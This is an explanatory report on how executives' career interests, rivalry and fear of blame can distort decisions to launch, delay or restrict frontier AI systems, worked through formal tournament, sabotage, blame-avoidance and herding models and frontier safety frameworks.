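# How internal politics distorts decisions to release AI systems

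## Who decides on a release, and what counts as internal politics

A release decision is any choice a company makes to launch, delay, restrict or cancel an AI system. This includes choosing to limit access to a few vetted customers or to use the system only inside the company. The people who take part in these decisions also compete for jobs and credit, and they want to avoid blame if the system does harm. They are engaging in internal politics when they pursue those interests at the expense of the company's stated goals. This can lead to a reckless launch or a delay that protects nobody.

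No published study appears to measure how often internal politics distorts release decisions at AI companies, so much of what can be said about it is inferred from other organisations. The decisions are also getting harder. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models (the most capable ones) for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

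### From training to launch

Suppose a company has just trained a model that can write and run software on its own. The research head's staff built it, and within days engineers elsewhere in the company want to use it. Letting them use it is already a release decision. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. It notes that frontier companies often deploy "helpful-only" versions this way, which are designed to comply with any request. The least restrained version of a model may therefore be in use inside the company well before anyone meets to discuss a launch.

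Meanwhile the safety head's team tests what the model can do in dangerous fields such as cyberattack and tries to get round its safeguards. Outside evaluators may do the same. Whatever the results, someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. Many developers have tried to answer that in advance with a safety framework, a set of published rules that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and approvals. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with one in its overview, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

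The safety head's staff then write a safety report. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm, requires its signatories to include in such a report a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company reached its decision, including any influence from outside evaluators. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this kind of justification as useful both for supporting the decision and for signalling compliance to regulators. These are different purposes, and a document that has to defend a decision later is not always the best guide to making it.

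The report goes to a safety review body, an internal group that examines a system before release and either approves it or advises those who do. In the imagined company it only advises. The product head, who has promised customers a date, argues for launching, and the research head and the safety head give their views. The chief executive, who can overrule the review body, then gives or refuses the sign-off, the recorded approval that a launch requires. The board can overrule the chief executive, but it meets four times a year and hears about the model mainly from the chief executive.

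*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's framework, which leaves the go/no-go decision to senior leadership. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders recalled that OpenAI's chief executive was the main decision maker and that the safety advisory group could only advise.

The European code divides the work more carefully. An executive such as the head of research or product owns the risk, so the person whose business creates the danger also has to manage it. A different executive, who must not run research or product, monitors that work and carries out risk assessments. An audit function gives assurance to the board or a similar independent body, and a committee at that level oversees all of this. The measure that assigns these jobs doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto or require an independent reporting line, under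 which reviewers answer to the board or an outside body and not to the executives whose project they review. Signatories may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable using criteria it has written and justified itself, so much depends on who inside the company controls that decision.

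### What counts as politics

*The Definition of Organizational Politics* (1990), a review of the literature, found no consensus on what organisational politics is. *Political Behavior in Organizations*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, follows the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer in defining it broadly, as what people do inside an organisation to gain and use power to get the outcome they prefer when there is uncertainty or disagreement about the choice. By that definition, a safety head who fights for a delay because she believes the model is dangerous is engaged in politics.

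Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, defined politics by how executives behaved. They interviewed every member of the top management team at eight microcomputer firms near San Francisco and traced one major decision at each, three of them about new products. They counted as politics the often covert things executives did to increase their influence: withholding information, controlling agendas, lobbying colleagues one at a time, and holding meetings behind the chief executive's back. They did not count open argument in which executives shared their information, however heated it became.

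For release decisions, it is more useful to define internal politics by aim than by conduct. Under this definition, internal politics is action inside an organisation aimed at one's own position, where that differs from what one would do for the organisation's stated goals. The drawback is that an observer can see conduct but mostly has to guess at aims. The two definitions also classify some people differently. At the firm that Eisenhardt and Bourgeois call First, the vice-president of marketing privately lobbied the president to slow down a change of company name that the entire team opposed. That is political conduct, but perhaps without a political aim. An executive who praises the chief executive's favourite project in an open meeting, with all the data on the screen, purely to be noticed, counts as political only under the definition based on aim.

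Three forms matter here, and the imagined launch has room for all of them.

*Sabotage* means deliberately lowering a colleague's chance of success, either by acting against them or by withholding help or information. For example, suppose the research head and the product head both want to be the next chief executive. The research head knows that one of her engineers could repair a fault in the model's safeguards within a week, but she keeps the engineer on other work until the product head has missed the launch date.

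*Strategic endorsement* is backing a project on the record because of how it will affect one's own standing, whatever one thinks of the project's merits. For example, a head of safety might think the tests are too limited to support a launch, but recommend going ahead because the chief executive has already praised the model to the board and will soon be choosing a deputy.

*Blame avoidance* is making or recording decisions so as to escape responsibility if they go wrong. For example, the chief executive suspects that the safeguards are weak and could find out by ordering two more weeks of tests. Instead, he asks an outside consultancy a narrower question and files its reassuring letter.

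Sabotage and strategic endorsement can each either speed up or delay a release. If the research head had known of a hidden flaw and kept quiet so that the product head would launch and be blamed, sabotage would have caused a reckless release. If the chief executive had been known for caution, the safety head might have won favour by backing a six-month testing programme for a model she thought was ready. The effect of blame avoidance also varies, depending on which failure people expect to answer for. A reviewer who would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for a punctual launch has reason to keep asking for tests, while a chief executive who would be blamed for losing customers has reason to stop asking. A bad launch or a long delay therefore doesn't by itself show whether politics influenced the decision.

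An OpenStax chapter lists conditions that encourage political behaviour in organisations: ambiguous goals, scarce resources, changing technology, decisions that no routine covers, and reorganisation. A frontier release plausibly meets most of them, which is a reason to expect some political behaviour at AI companies but doesn't show how often it occurs. In a survey the chapter cites, managers ranked coordination between departments among the most political kinds of decision, and hiring and discipline, which have clear procedures, among the least. The chapter adds that politics isn't always harmful, because an organisation's survival sometimes depends on a department successfully challenging an outdated policy.

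### Why it is hard to see

A sincere decision to approve or block a release looks the same on paper as a political one. Each consists of a signature, a date and some reasons, and someone who approves a release to get promoted will naturally give the reasons a sincere colleague would have given.

Organisations often have little written procedure for deciding whether to continue an AI project. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations abandon such projects, using a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. Most of the practitioners reported no specific process for making the decision. Respondents described 12 abandoned systems and 5 that their organisations had continued but that they thought should have been stopped. Organisational dynamics played a part in 9 of those 17 cases, compared with no more than 10 of the 91 abandoned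 systems from the incident database. The two groups contain different kinds of system, and the survey is very small. The category also includes shifting priorities and weak support from leaders, so the nine cases may not all be political decisions. Still, the gap is what one would expect if outsiders seldom learn an organisation's internal reasons.

Asking participants about motives is of limited help. When Eisenhardt and Bourgeois combined executives' separate accounts, the teams agreed on when each decision began, when it was made and how. The few contradictions usually concerned what one person assumed about another's motives or opinions. Those interviews covered recent or current business decisions. After an AI system has caused harm, participants may be facing lawsuits or protecting their jobs and reputations, and each has a reason to remember a colleague's motives as worse than their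 own. Even before any failure, the people describing a company's motives may be sincere, but they have a stake in the matter. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to delays made for security reasons in training a recent model.

### Competition, disagreement and error

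A company can release a dangerous system, or sit on a safe one, without any internal politics at all.

The most familiar alternative explanation is pressure from competing companies. Saunders defines racing as taking an action that would be bad for others, and justifying it on the ground that it improves one's chance of winning and that the world is better off if one wins than if a rival does. An executive can reason this way without thinking about promotion. If competition drove a release, the timing should follow the rival's plans, and colleagues with nothing personal to gain should have favoured the launch in private as well as in the meeting. If people kept arguing for speed after the rival had dropped out, or if the only people arguing for it were those whose bonuses depended on the date, politics would be the better explanation. Both motives can be present, because a product head who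 wants credit will also cite the competitor. But competition does not automatically produce politics. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois studied eight firms in the same turbulent industry, and only the four with the most powerful chief executives had highly political management teams. A study of eight small firms in the mid-1980s cannot establish a general rule, but it is evidence against treating politics as merely a by-product of a fast-moving market.

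Honest disagreement is harder to rule out, because people can reasonably interpret the facts about frontier models in different ways. Some of the insiders in Mills's account think researchers can work out how to control the most advanced models, while others doubt it and want companies to stop training new ones. People who disagree in good faith should argue the same way in private as in public, adjust their views when new test results arrive, and sometimes take positions that go against their own interests. Zap, the best performer among the microcomputer firms, had some of the sharpest conflict and little politics. Its vice-president of manufacturing stood to make a great deal of money if the company went public, but was content to raise the option and let the president decide against it.

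When people side with the same colleagues whatever the issue, something other than the issue probably divides them. At the company First, the heads of finance and marketing both opposed the name change, but each turned to his usual partner instead of joining forces with the other.

Some failures are plain error, as when a tester misreads a result or a team discovers late that its data could never have supported the product. One respondent to Chappidi and Singh described a project that ended when the team realised that a method "our colleague was set on" was not scientifically rigorous. We can't tell from the description whether the colleague was simply wrong or was using the method to gain recognition. How people respond to such a discovery is better evidence, because those who have made an honest mistake generally correct it once they hear of it. Honest mistakes also should not consistently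 favour the prospects of the people who make them. If someone received a warning and did nothing with it, the inaction needs an explanation other than error.

The hardest cases to classify fall between error and politics. Saunders argues that people who have put years into building a system and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its dangers, and OpenStax observes that many managers believe their manoeuvres for their own department serve the whole organisation. Someone who has talked herself into a convenient belief is not aiming at her own advantage, so she is not engaged in politics by the definition above, although the release decision suffers just as much. Her private messages would not expose her, because they would match what she says in public. The most telling test would be to give the same file to reviewers whose promotion depends on the launch and to reviewers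 whose promotion does not. If their answers differ, self-interest is at work, consciously or otherwise. Comparing the recorded votes with dated private estimates written before the meeting would then help to separate the people who misjudged the risk from those who misreported their judgement.

Nobody has published such a comparison for an AI release, so this report draws on several kinds of evidence. It begins with formal models, which show when a self-interested person would obstruct a project, support it or vote to avoid blame, but not whether real people do so. It then covers experiments that test this under controlled conditions, surveys and interviews in which managers and AI ethics staff describe their experience at work, and official inquiries that had access to internal documents on failed launches in other fields. Next, it turns to sworn testimony about OpenAI, followed by accounts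 from companies and departing staff. This evidence is the closest to AI release decisions, but it comes from people with a great deal to defend. The report then covers the rules on who may approve or stop a release, and the decision structures that have resisted pressure elsewhere.

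## When a rival obstructs a project and when he backs it

The standard economic account of sabotage at work is Edward Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). Personnel managers often argue that small differences in pay keep the peace. Lazear thought this far from obvious, since good workers may resent the arrangement. But he found a case for small differences wherever a firm rewards people by comparing them with each other. In such a contest, called a tournament, the prize depends on rank, not absolute performance, so a candidate can win either by doing well or by making someone else do badly.

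Promotion is the usual example. Three executives competed to succeed Jack Welch, who left as chief executive of General Electric in 2001, and Jeffrey Immelt won. His base pay rose from $1 million as a vice-president to $2.75 million in his first year as chief executive. In *Personnel Economics*, Lazear and Shaw (2007) remark that no one's skills grow that fast. They see the top salary mainly as an incentive for the people below who hope to earn it.

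### How a prize buys sabotage

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, restate Lazear's model in a few lines of algebra. A worker puts effort e into his own job and sabotage s into damaging his opponent's. The opponent does the same, in amounts E and S. Their outputs are:

worker's output = e − S + luck

opponent's output = E − s + luck

Whoever produces more wins, so the worker wins if his effort and sabotage, e + s, plus his luck exceed his opponent's effort and sabotage, E + S, plus the opponent's luck. Sabotage counts as much as effort because lowering the opponent's output by one unit widens the worker's lead as much as raising his own output by one unit.

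Let W be the winner's pay, L the loser's pay, and g the amount by which one more unit of lead raises the chance of winning. A worker adds effort until the last unit costs him as much as it brings in, and he does the same with sabotage:

marginal cost of effort = marginal cost of sabotage = (W − L) × g

A rival who sabotages a project has to hide it and risks punishment. If the firm widens the gap between the winner's reward (W) and the loser's (L), rivals have more to gain from winning, so they work harder and sabotage each other more.

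An example with invented costs shows why a firm might then want a narrower gap. Suppose effort costs a worker e²/2 and sabotage costs him 3s²/2, which makes sabotage three times as hard. He will choose one unit of sabotage for every three units of effort. If sabotage were impossible, the best gap would draw out one unit of effort, which costs the worker a half and leaves a net gain of a half. With sabotage possible, the same gap still draws out one unit of effort, but his opponent destroys a third of it, and the remaining two-thirds only equals the cost of the worker's effort and sabotage, so there is no net gain. Halving the gap gives a net gain of one-sixth, which is the most the firm can get.

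Lazear's main result is that, more generally, some compression of pay is efficient among people whom a firm compares with one another. But a narrower pay gap also reduces honest effort. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of later research, reports that two economists went further and proposed abandoning tournaments where sabotage is a serious threat. The survey also finds good support for the link between prizes and sabotage in laboratory experiments and in sport.

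When there are three or more contestants, Chowdhury and Gürtler add, the most able one usually attracts the most sabotage, because she is the one the others have to beat. Talented people may respond by staying out of the contest or by taking care not to get ahead too early. Their example from the technology industry is Microsoft under Steve Ballmer, where the review system ranked employees against each other. An engineer there reported that people openly sabotaged their colleagues' work or, more subtly, withheld information from them. One engineer's account doesn't establish how common this was. But a release decision would be most exposed to withheld information, because the people who decide depend on what others tell them about the system.

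People may also conceal bad news when they are not rivals. *Self‐managed work teams* presents a formal model of teams whose members do different kinds of task, in which unequal pay leads workers to hide bad news so that their co-workers stay motivated. The paper also recommends narrowing pay differences. This would probably have less effect at the top of an AI company, because whoever becomes chief executive also gains control over what the company releases, and a smaller salary would not make that control less valuable.

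In Lazear's tournament, the prize goes to whoever produced more, regardless of why the loser produced less. The reason matters a good deal in an executive contest, because a board choosing a chief executive would surely ask about it.

### The rival who gains by helping

*A Model of Selection and Policy Concerns* (Delgado-Vega and Shaver, 2025) analyzes what happens when someone asks a rival to back a project. It opens with the example of Napoleon Bonaparte, a general who in 1797 was lobbying the Directory, the five-man government of France, to let him invade Egypt. The Directors wanted Egypt, but they had reason to fear Napoleon. He had just won a campaign in Italy with meagre funding and few reinforcements from them, which had greatly improved his reputation. This time they gave him what he asked for, including nearly 25,000 infantry. The historian Andrew Roberts, quoted in the paper, thought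 the Directors could gain either way, because Napoleon might conquer Egypt for France or come home defeated and diminished.

The formal model has a leader, a rival and a committee. The leader proposes a project, and the rival then publicly helps or sabotages it. The project's chance of success depends on the leader's ability and on what the rival did. Nobody knows her ability for certain, so the committee uses the outcome and the rival's conduct to revise its opinion of her. Its opinion of the rival does not change. The committee then gives a prize, such as the leadership of the organisation, to whichever of the two it now thinks is more likely to be capable.

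The rival cares about both the prize and the effects the project would have if it succeeded, which he may think good or bad. Neither helping nor sabotaging the project has any direct downside for him.

Home Depot is the paper's corporate example. Its chief executive, Robert Nardelli, was one of the two men Immelt had beaten at General Electric. Nardelli lost his job amid criticism of the company's slow growth, and his successor was Frank Blake, a longtime protégé who had played a key part in carrying out Nardelli's strategy. This is the sort of succession the model describes, though nothing in the case shows that Blake helped Nardelli with the succession in mind.

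### What the committee concludes

Delgado-Vega and Shaver illustrate one of their figures with this formula:

chance of success = 1/20 + h/3 + 6q/25

Here h is 1 if the rival helps and 0 if he sabotages, and q is 1 if the leader is able and 0 if she isn't. The numbers are illustrative and were not estimated from any organisation. The committee initially thinks the leader is equally likely to be able or not.

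If the rival helps, an able leader succeeds with probability 0.05 + 0.333 + 0.24, or about 0.623, and so fails with probability 0.377. A leader who lacks ability fails with probability 0.617. Because the committee began at even odds, after a failure it believes the leader is able with probability 0.377 / (0.377 + 0.617), or about 0.38. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| What the committee sees | Probability if she is able | Probability if she is not | Belief that she is able |
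|---|---|---|---|
| Failure with the rival's help | 0.377 | 0.617 | 0.38 |
| Failure after sabotage | 0.710 | 0.950 | 0.43 |
| Success with the rival's help | 0.623 | 0.383 | 0.62 |
| Success despite sabotage | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.85 |

Failure damages a leader's reputation more when a rival helped her than when he sabotaged her, because it is stronger evidence that she lacks ability. Almost any leader fails under sabotage, so one without ability is only 1.34 times as likely to fail as an able one. With help, the ratio is 1.64. Success improves her reputation more under sabotage than with help, as it did for Napoleon after Italy, because leaders without ability hardly ever succeed when sabotaged.

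The rival's help therefore lowers the committee's opinion of the leader after both success and failure. It doesn't lower her standing on average, because it also raises the chance of success from 17% to about 50%. Weighted by how often they arise, the committee's beliefs about her average 0.50 whatever the rival does. He controls how far each outcome moves the committee's opinion of her, and whether any outcome moves it past their opinion of him.

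### Which rivals help

Suppose the committee thinks a rival is able with probability 0.40. If he sabotages the leader's project and it fails, the committee's estimate that she is able drops to 0.43, still above his, and if it succeeds he can't overtake her, so sabotage can't win him the job. If he helps and the project fails, the estimate for her drops to 0.38 and he gets the job. That happens about half the time, so he helps, even though he gets the job only if the project fails.

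The rival would back even a project he thought harmful. Helping gives him a 0.497 chance of the prize and raises the chance of a harmful success by one-third. It is worthwhile to him if a third of the harm is less than 0.497 of the prize's value to him, so he would accept harm of up to 1.49 times that value. Strategic endorsement, in which a self-interested person publicly backs a project he would prefer to see abandoned, is therefore a formal result.

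A rival at 0.50 sabotages the project, as Lazear's work would suggest. Any failure puts the leader below him, whether or not he caused it, and sabotage raises the chance of failure from about 50% to 83%. This holds if he values the prize more than the project's success, which the model assumes.

A rival at 0.70 is already ahead and can lose only if the leader succeeds without his help. If he sabotages the project, there is a 17% chance that she succeeds anyway. If he helps, she can rise no higher than 0.62, so he stays ahead. To remove the 17% risk, he will help even if the project's success causes harm worth up to 0.51 of the prize.

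The boundaries follow from the table. Rivals between 0.38 and 0.43 help so that the leader is left with the blame, those between 0.43 and 0.62 sabotage the project, and those between 0.62 and 0.85 help to get a share of the credit. A rival below 0.38 can't win and one above 0.85 can't lose, so either helps only if he wants the project to succeed.

These boundaries also explain why Delgado-Vega and Shaver find that a larger prize can increase help, whereas earlier work on tournaments found that it increases sabotage. The rival at 0.40 accepts harm of up to 1.49 times the prize, so doubling the prize doubles the harm he will accept. The earlier finding, Lazear's, still holds among near equals. A rival at 0.50 would help if he cared more about the project than about a small prize, but he would sabotage it if the prize were large enough to outweigh the project. Whether a company should worry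 about the size of the prize therefore depends on how close the candidates are, so a single rule about pay compression won't suit every case.

With these numbers, blame is the motive only in a range about five percentage points wide. To act on it, the rival would have to know what the committee thinks of both of them more precisely than any real executive could. The model also assumes that support doesn't help an able leader much more than a weak one, as when generous funding makes up for flaws in a plan. If support helped only an able leader, success with it would be better evidence of her ability than success despite sabotage, and the rival could no longer use it to take a share of the credit. Delgado-Vega and Shaver show that the rival can still have these motives for helping when his own ability also affects the outcome, but only for some values of that effect.

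### A leader who knows what her rival wants

In Delgado-Vega and Shaver's model, the leader anticipates all this when she chooses how far the project leans towards her own preferences and away from the rival's. In their example, a successful project gives her 0.5 plus the amount of lean and gives the rival 0.5 minus that amount. The prize is worth 0.5, and she would most like a lean of 1.6.

To win over a rival with no hope of getting her job, she has to cut the lean to 0.5, the point at which success is worth nothing to him. She can concede much less to a rival at 0.40, who will accept a lean of up to 1.245 because agreeing also gives him a chance of replacing her.

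She is better off with him, even though she now keeps her job only about half the time. Her expected payoff is about 1.13, compared with 1.00 when the rival has no hope of replacing her and 0.44 when he is nearly her equal and sabotages her. She would therefore choose a deputy who is somewhat weaker than she is but strong enough to take over if she fails badly.

If the same holds in an AI company, a chief executive who wants to launch with thin safeguards could win the support of an ambitious deputy with fewer concessions than he would need to offer one with no prospects. The ambitious deputy would agree to terms he thought dangerous. An outsider who saw two senior people agree might be reassured, even though they agreed because of what each hoped to gain.

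In the model, the leader and the rival interact only once, and the leader can't dismiss the rival. Both assumptions are doubtful for people who regularly attend release meetings together, and Delgado-Vega and Shaver leave repeated interaction to future work. *Embracing the Enemy* (Delgado-Vega and Schneider, 2024) studies repeated interaction in an organisation where a leader can endorse one of two subordinates. In that setting, even a leader whose aims completely match one subordinate's may persistently endorse the other. The mechanism is different, but in both models an endorsement doesn't reliably show what the endorser wants.

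### When nobody can see who helped

Everything so far depends on the committee knowing what the rival did. Delgado-Vega and Shaver note that if it sees only the outcome, shifting blame and sharing credit are no longer reasons for him to help.

Hidden help can change the committee's opinion only by changing whether the project succeeds, and the leader always looks better after a success than after a failure. A rival who wants her job therefore has no career reason to help. If he also expects the project to do harm, he won't help at all. If he expects it to do good, his wish for it to succeed now conflicts with his ambition, and he helps only some of the time in the range where he would have helped openly to leave her with the blame.

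Secrecy therefore removes the reason to back a harmful project for show, but it also removes one reason to help with a good one. This model alone isn't enough to determine whether release committees should keep members' positions secret.

### From help to a signature

Nobody has tested the model on an AI release, so applying it to one is an inference, which holds better for some kinds of support than for others.

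It holds best when supporting a project means contributing work to it. In the imagined company of the previous section, the research head could help, in the model's sense, by lending her engineer to the product head and letting everyone know about it. The safeguards would improve and the launch would be more likely to go well, but if it failed anyway, the product head would have no excuse.

A sign-off may involve no work and have no effect on whether the launch succeeds. The chance of success then stays at 0.05 for a leader without ability and 0.29 for an able one. A failure leaves the committee's belief at 0.43 whether or not the rival signed, and a rival at 0.40 gains nothing by signing. If rivals still sign to help their careers, they must have some other reason, such as pleasing whoever decides on promotions.

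The outcome is worse if the rival knows about a flaw, signs off on the release, and says nothing. The board takes his signature as help, but the launch is no more likely to succeed than if he had sabotaged it. With the published numbers, it fails 83% of the time. When it does, the board's belief in the leader drops to 0.38, and the rival, at 0.40, gets the job. He would have got it about half the time by helping honestly and never by sabotaging openly. This calculation goes beyond Delgado-Vega and Shaver's model, in which the rival acts either in full view or unseen and never pretends to help. It combines the two harms that a release process should above all prevent, since the company launches a flawed system and then promotes the person who knew about the flaw.

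The trick works only if the board takes a signature as evidence of help. A more suspicious board would not, and the rival would be back in the situation where nobody can see what he did. The model's more hopeful result therefore applies only if the board can see more than a list of signatures. It has to be able to see which tests each person ran, which faults they reported, and whom they assigned to fix them.

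False support is less attractive in practice than in the model for two other reasons. A safety head who approves a system that later hurts people looks like a poor judge of safety, but in the model the committee never changes its opinion of the rival. This should restrain the reviewers more than it restrains a research head or a finance director, because the board won't promote either of them for their judgement of risk. A failed AI launch could also injure customers or ruin the company the rival hopes to run, which gives him a reason to speak up if he cares about either. The model assumes that a failed project does him no harm.

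### Stopping the project altogether

Unlike the sabotage in Delgado-Vega and Shaver's example, which a project can survive, a reviewer's veto rules out a successful launch. The closest formal parallel to such a veto comes from government. *A theory of policy sabotage* (Hirsch and Kastellec, 2022) asks why an opposition party would wreck a policy in full view of voters. Its case is the Republican effort to undermine the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. In the model, sabotage guarantees that the policy fails, the voter knows the sabotage happened, and the saboteur would have preferred the policy to work if no election were at stake.

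If the saboteur knows no more than the voter about the incumbent's ability, he sabotages only when she is somewhat unpopular, meaning that the voter is inclined to replace her but would keep her after a success. Sabotage then denies her the success that would have saved her. Against a somewhat popular incumbent, sabotage backfires because the voter is already inclined to keep her and never sees a failure without sabotage, which might have changed his mind.

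The result in the worked example is the same if sabotage makes failure certain. The committee would then learn nothing from a failure after sabotage, so its belief in the leader would stay at 0.50. Rivals between 0.38 and 0.50 would do better to help and hope that she fails on her own, while those between 0.50 and 0.62 would block her. By analogy, an executive slightly behind the sponsor of a launch gains nothing for himself by vetoing it, but one slightly ahead has a selfish reason to veto even a safe system.

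The same idea appears in the title of Kang (2022), *Let presidents fail*, and its subtitle describes Congress's deference to presidents as gambling on failure. Delgado-Vega and Shaver count the paper among those closest to their own. The analogy with companies is limited because parties disagree about policy and answer to voters, while executives are supposed to share a goal and answer to a board that can question them in private.

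A safety head also usually knows more about the system than the board does, and Hirsch and Kastellec's results are less definite when the saboteur knows how able the incumbent is. The voter then tries to infer something from the sabotage itself, and his inference depends on what he expected. For the same somewhat unpopular incumbent, the model allows outcomes in which the saboteur never acts, always acts, or sometimes acts, and does so more often if the incumbent is able than if he is weak. In the last outcome, sabotage improves the incumbent's reputation, but the saboteur goes ahead because a success would improve it even more. A board that saw a rival fight a launch could reasonably take his opposition as a sign that the launch was good, which would be a serious mistake if the opposition was sincere.

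Timing might help to distinguish self-interested objections to a launch from sincere ones. *Dynamic Policy Sabotage* models how an opposition obstructs a government's policies over its term. In the model, sabotage of moderately popular policies intensifies as the next election approaches, while very popular policies are not sabotaged. If executives behave similarly, self-interested objections should multiply in the months before a promotion and fall away afterwards, whereas sincere objections should follow the test results. A company that keeps dated records of who objected to what could check which pattern its own objections fit.

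## How fear of blame changes what committees approve

An executive with no rival and no hope of promotion can still distort a release decision to protect the position he has. Political scientists have studied this motive mostly in governments. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Such politicians keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else, find a scapegoat, or join whichever side is winning. Release committees are judged by boards, regulators and courts, which, like voters, probably notice one accident more than a long run of uneventful launches.

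Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), sorts blame avoidance into strategies of presentation, agency and policy. Presentation strategies try to change how people see the harm. If the imagined company's model gave dangerous medical advice, the chief executive might argue that users had ignored the warnings, or say as little as possible until press coverage faded. Agency strategies try to change who appears responsible. Before the launch, the chief executive might hand the approval to a committee so no single person decided, and a newly appointed product head might keep his predecessor's launch date so he could say he had inherited it. Policy strategies change the decision itself. The committee might copy a competitor's safeguards because nobody could then call its choice unusual, even if other safeguards would have protected users better.

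Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish avoiding blame in anticipation of trouble from avoiding it in reaction to trouble. The first matters more to release decisions, because a company that is explaining an accident has already released the system.

Fear of blame can also do good. Hood argues that blame helps to establish who is responsible, and a reviewer who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to read the test results. Dodging blame may be less useful than executives think. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it.

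### When fear stops a launch and when it hurries one

Fear of blame can greatly change how much risk a person will accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that a launch would earn the company 10 if the model is sound and lose it 190 if the model has a fatal flaw. The company gains on average from launching if the chance of a flaw is below 5%. Now suppose that everyone would blame the safety head for an accident, but hardly anyone would notice the gain missed through a delay. If she weighs the full loss of 190 but only a tenth of the gain of 10, she will approve a launch only when the chance of a flaw is below about 0.5%. She will object to every launch with a risk between 0.5% and 5%, although the company would gain from them on average.

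Anyone who reviews a product that could cause a sudden, visible accident is in roughly her position. Investigators can find out who approved a model that criminals used to shut down a hospital's computers, but patients who would have been helped by a diagnostic tool that was delayed for six months never learn that anyone made a decision about them. Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* describes a similar problem in American politics, where negative messages exploit people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains and tend to produce stalemate.

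The bias reverses when delay is easy to trace and harm is not. Everyone will know if the product head misses the date he promised customers. If the harm is slightly worse advice to millions of users, he might answer for only a tenth of it, and would then favour launching with up to a 34% chance of a flaw. A committee may also be cautious only where outsiders can see. If it refuses a public launch while engineers keep using an unrestrained version internally, it escapes most of the blame without reducing the risks of internal use.

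### Why a second reviewer copies the first

People also judge each reviewer on a committee against the others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. The paper discusses decisions within firms as well as stock markets.

In the model that Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) describe in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, two managers decide in turn on the same investment. Each may be competent or not, and neither knows which. Competent managers receive the same informative signal, so they are right or wrong together, while an incompetent manager's signal is pure noise. Their employers see how the investment turns out and then judge them both.

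Here is a version with invented numbers. A launch is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and each of two reviewers is equally likely to be competent or not. Competent reviewers read the test results correctly 80% of the time and always reach the same reading. An incompetent reviewer might as well toss a coin. If both reviewers act on their own readings, the employer should reach these beliefs about the second one when the truth comes out:

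| What happened | Belief that the second reviewer is competent |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 0.65 |
| Only the second was right | 0.53 |
| Both were wrong | 0.46 |
| Only the second was wrong | 0.13 |

A shared mistake does little damage, because misleading tests might have fooled two competent people. A solitary mistake is close to proof of incompetence.

Suppose the first reviewer has approved, but the second reads the results as unfavourable. The two readings cancel out, so she thinks the launch is as likely to be sound as flawed. Objecting would lower her reputation to 0.33 on average, while approving would raise it to 0.56, or leave it at 0.50 once her employer realises that she always agrees. She therefore approves, and the company decides without her evidence. Her reputation would also fall to 0.33 if her objection stopped the launch, because nobody would learn whether she was right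 and her employer would know only that the reviewers disagreed.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this copying doesn't generally require competent managers to make the same mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein had believed it did. Suppose competent reviewers err independently, and everyone initially thinks the launch is 60% likely to be sound. After two conflicting readings, the second reviewer is back at 60%. Her expected reputation is 0.48 if she approves and 0.42 if she objects, so she approves, even though a 40% chance of a fatal flaw may be far more than the company should accept.

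People also copy each other for reasons unrelated to their careers. In another of Bikhchandani and Sharma's examples, investors decide one after another, and each sees the earlier investors' choices but not their private signals about whether the investment is good. Once the first two have invested, the third does best to invest whatever her own signal, and so does everyone after her. Everybody therefore invests if two good signals come before two bad ones, but nobody does if the bad ones come first, although the evidence is the same. When each person's signal is right 55% of the time, the herd chooses wrongly 43.4% of the time, barely better than the 45% error rate of someone deciding alone. A release committee that hears its members in turn runs the same risk, and a unanimous record won't show whether the later speakers were protecting themselves or sincerely deferring.

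### Telling the boss what he already believes

A subordinate may have a good idea of what her boss thinks even without an earlier vote to copy. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that employees have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates their work subjectively.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, outlines a model in which a boss needs to estimate some number and an employee can work to produce an estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own and wants to reward hard work. If nobody will ever learn the true number, he can only compare her estimate with his. This encourages effort, because careful work brings her estimate closer to the truth, and his tends to be near it too. But it also encourages her to move her answer towards whatever she thinks he believes.

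Suppose a company's safety head is estimating the chance that criminals will get around a model's safeguards. Her tests suggest 8%, but she reports 4% because she thinks the chief executive believes 2%. He takes her estimate as independent support for his view, though much of the agreement comes from her adjusting to it. The temptation to adjust estimates this way is probably greatest for rare dangers, because years may pass before any event shows whose estimate was better.

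Prendergast found that a firm may do better to keep its employees honest by giving up incentive pay. Giving it up would help less with a safety head who fears for her job, since the chief executive could still dismiss her for an unwelcome answer.

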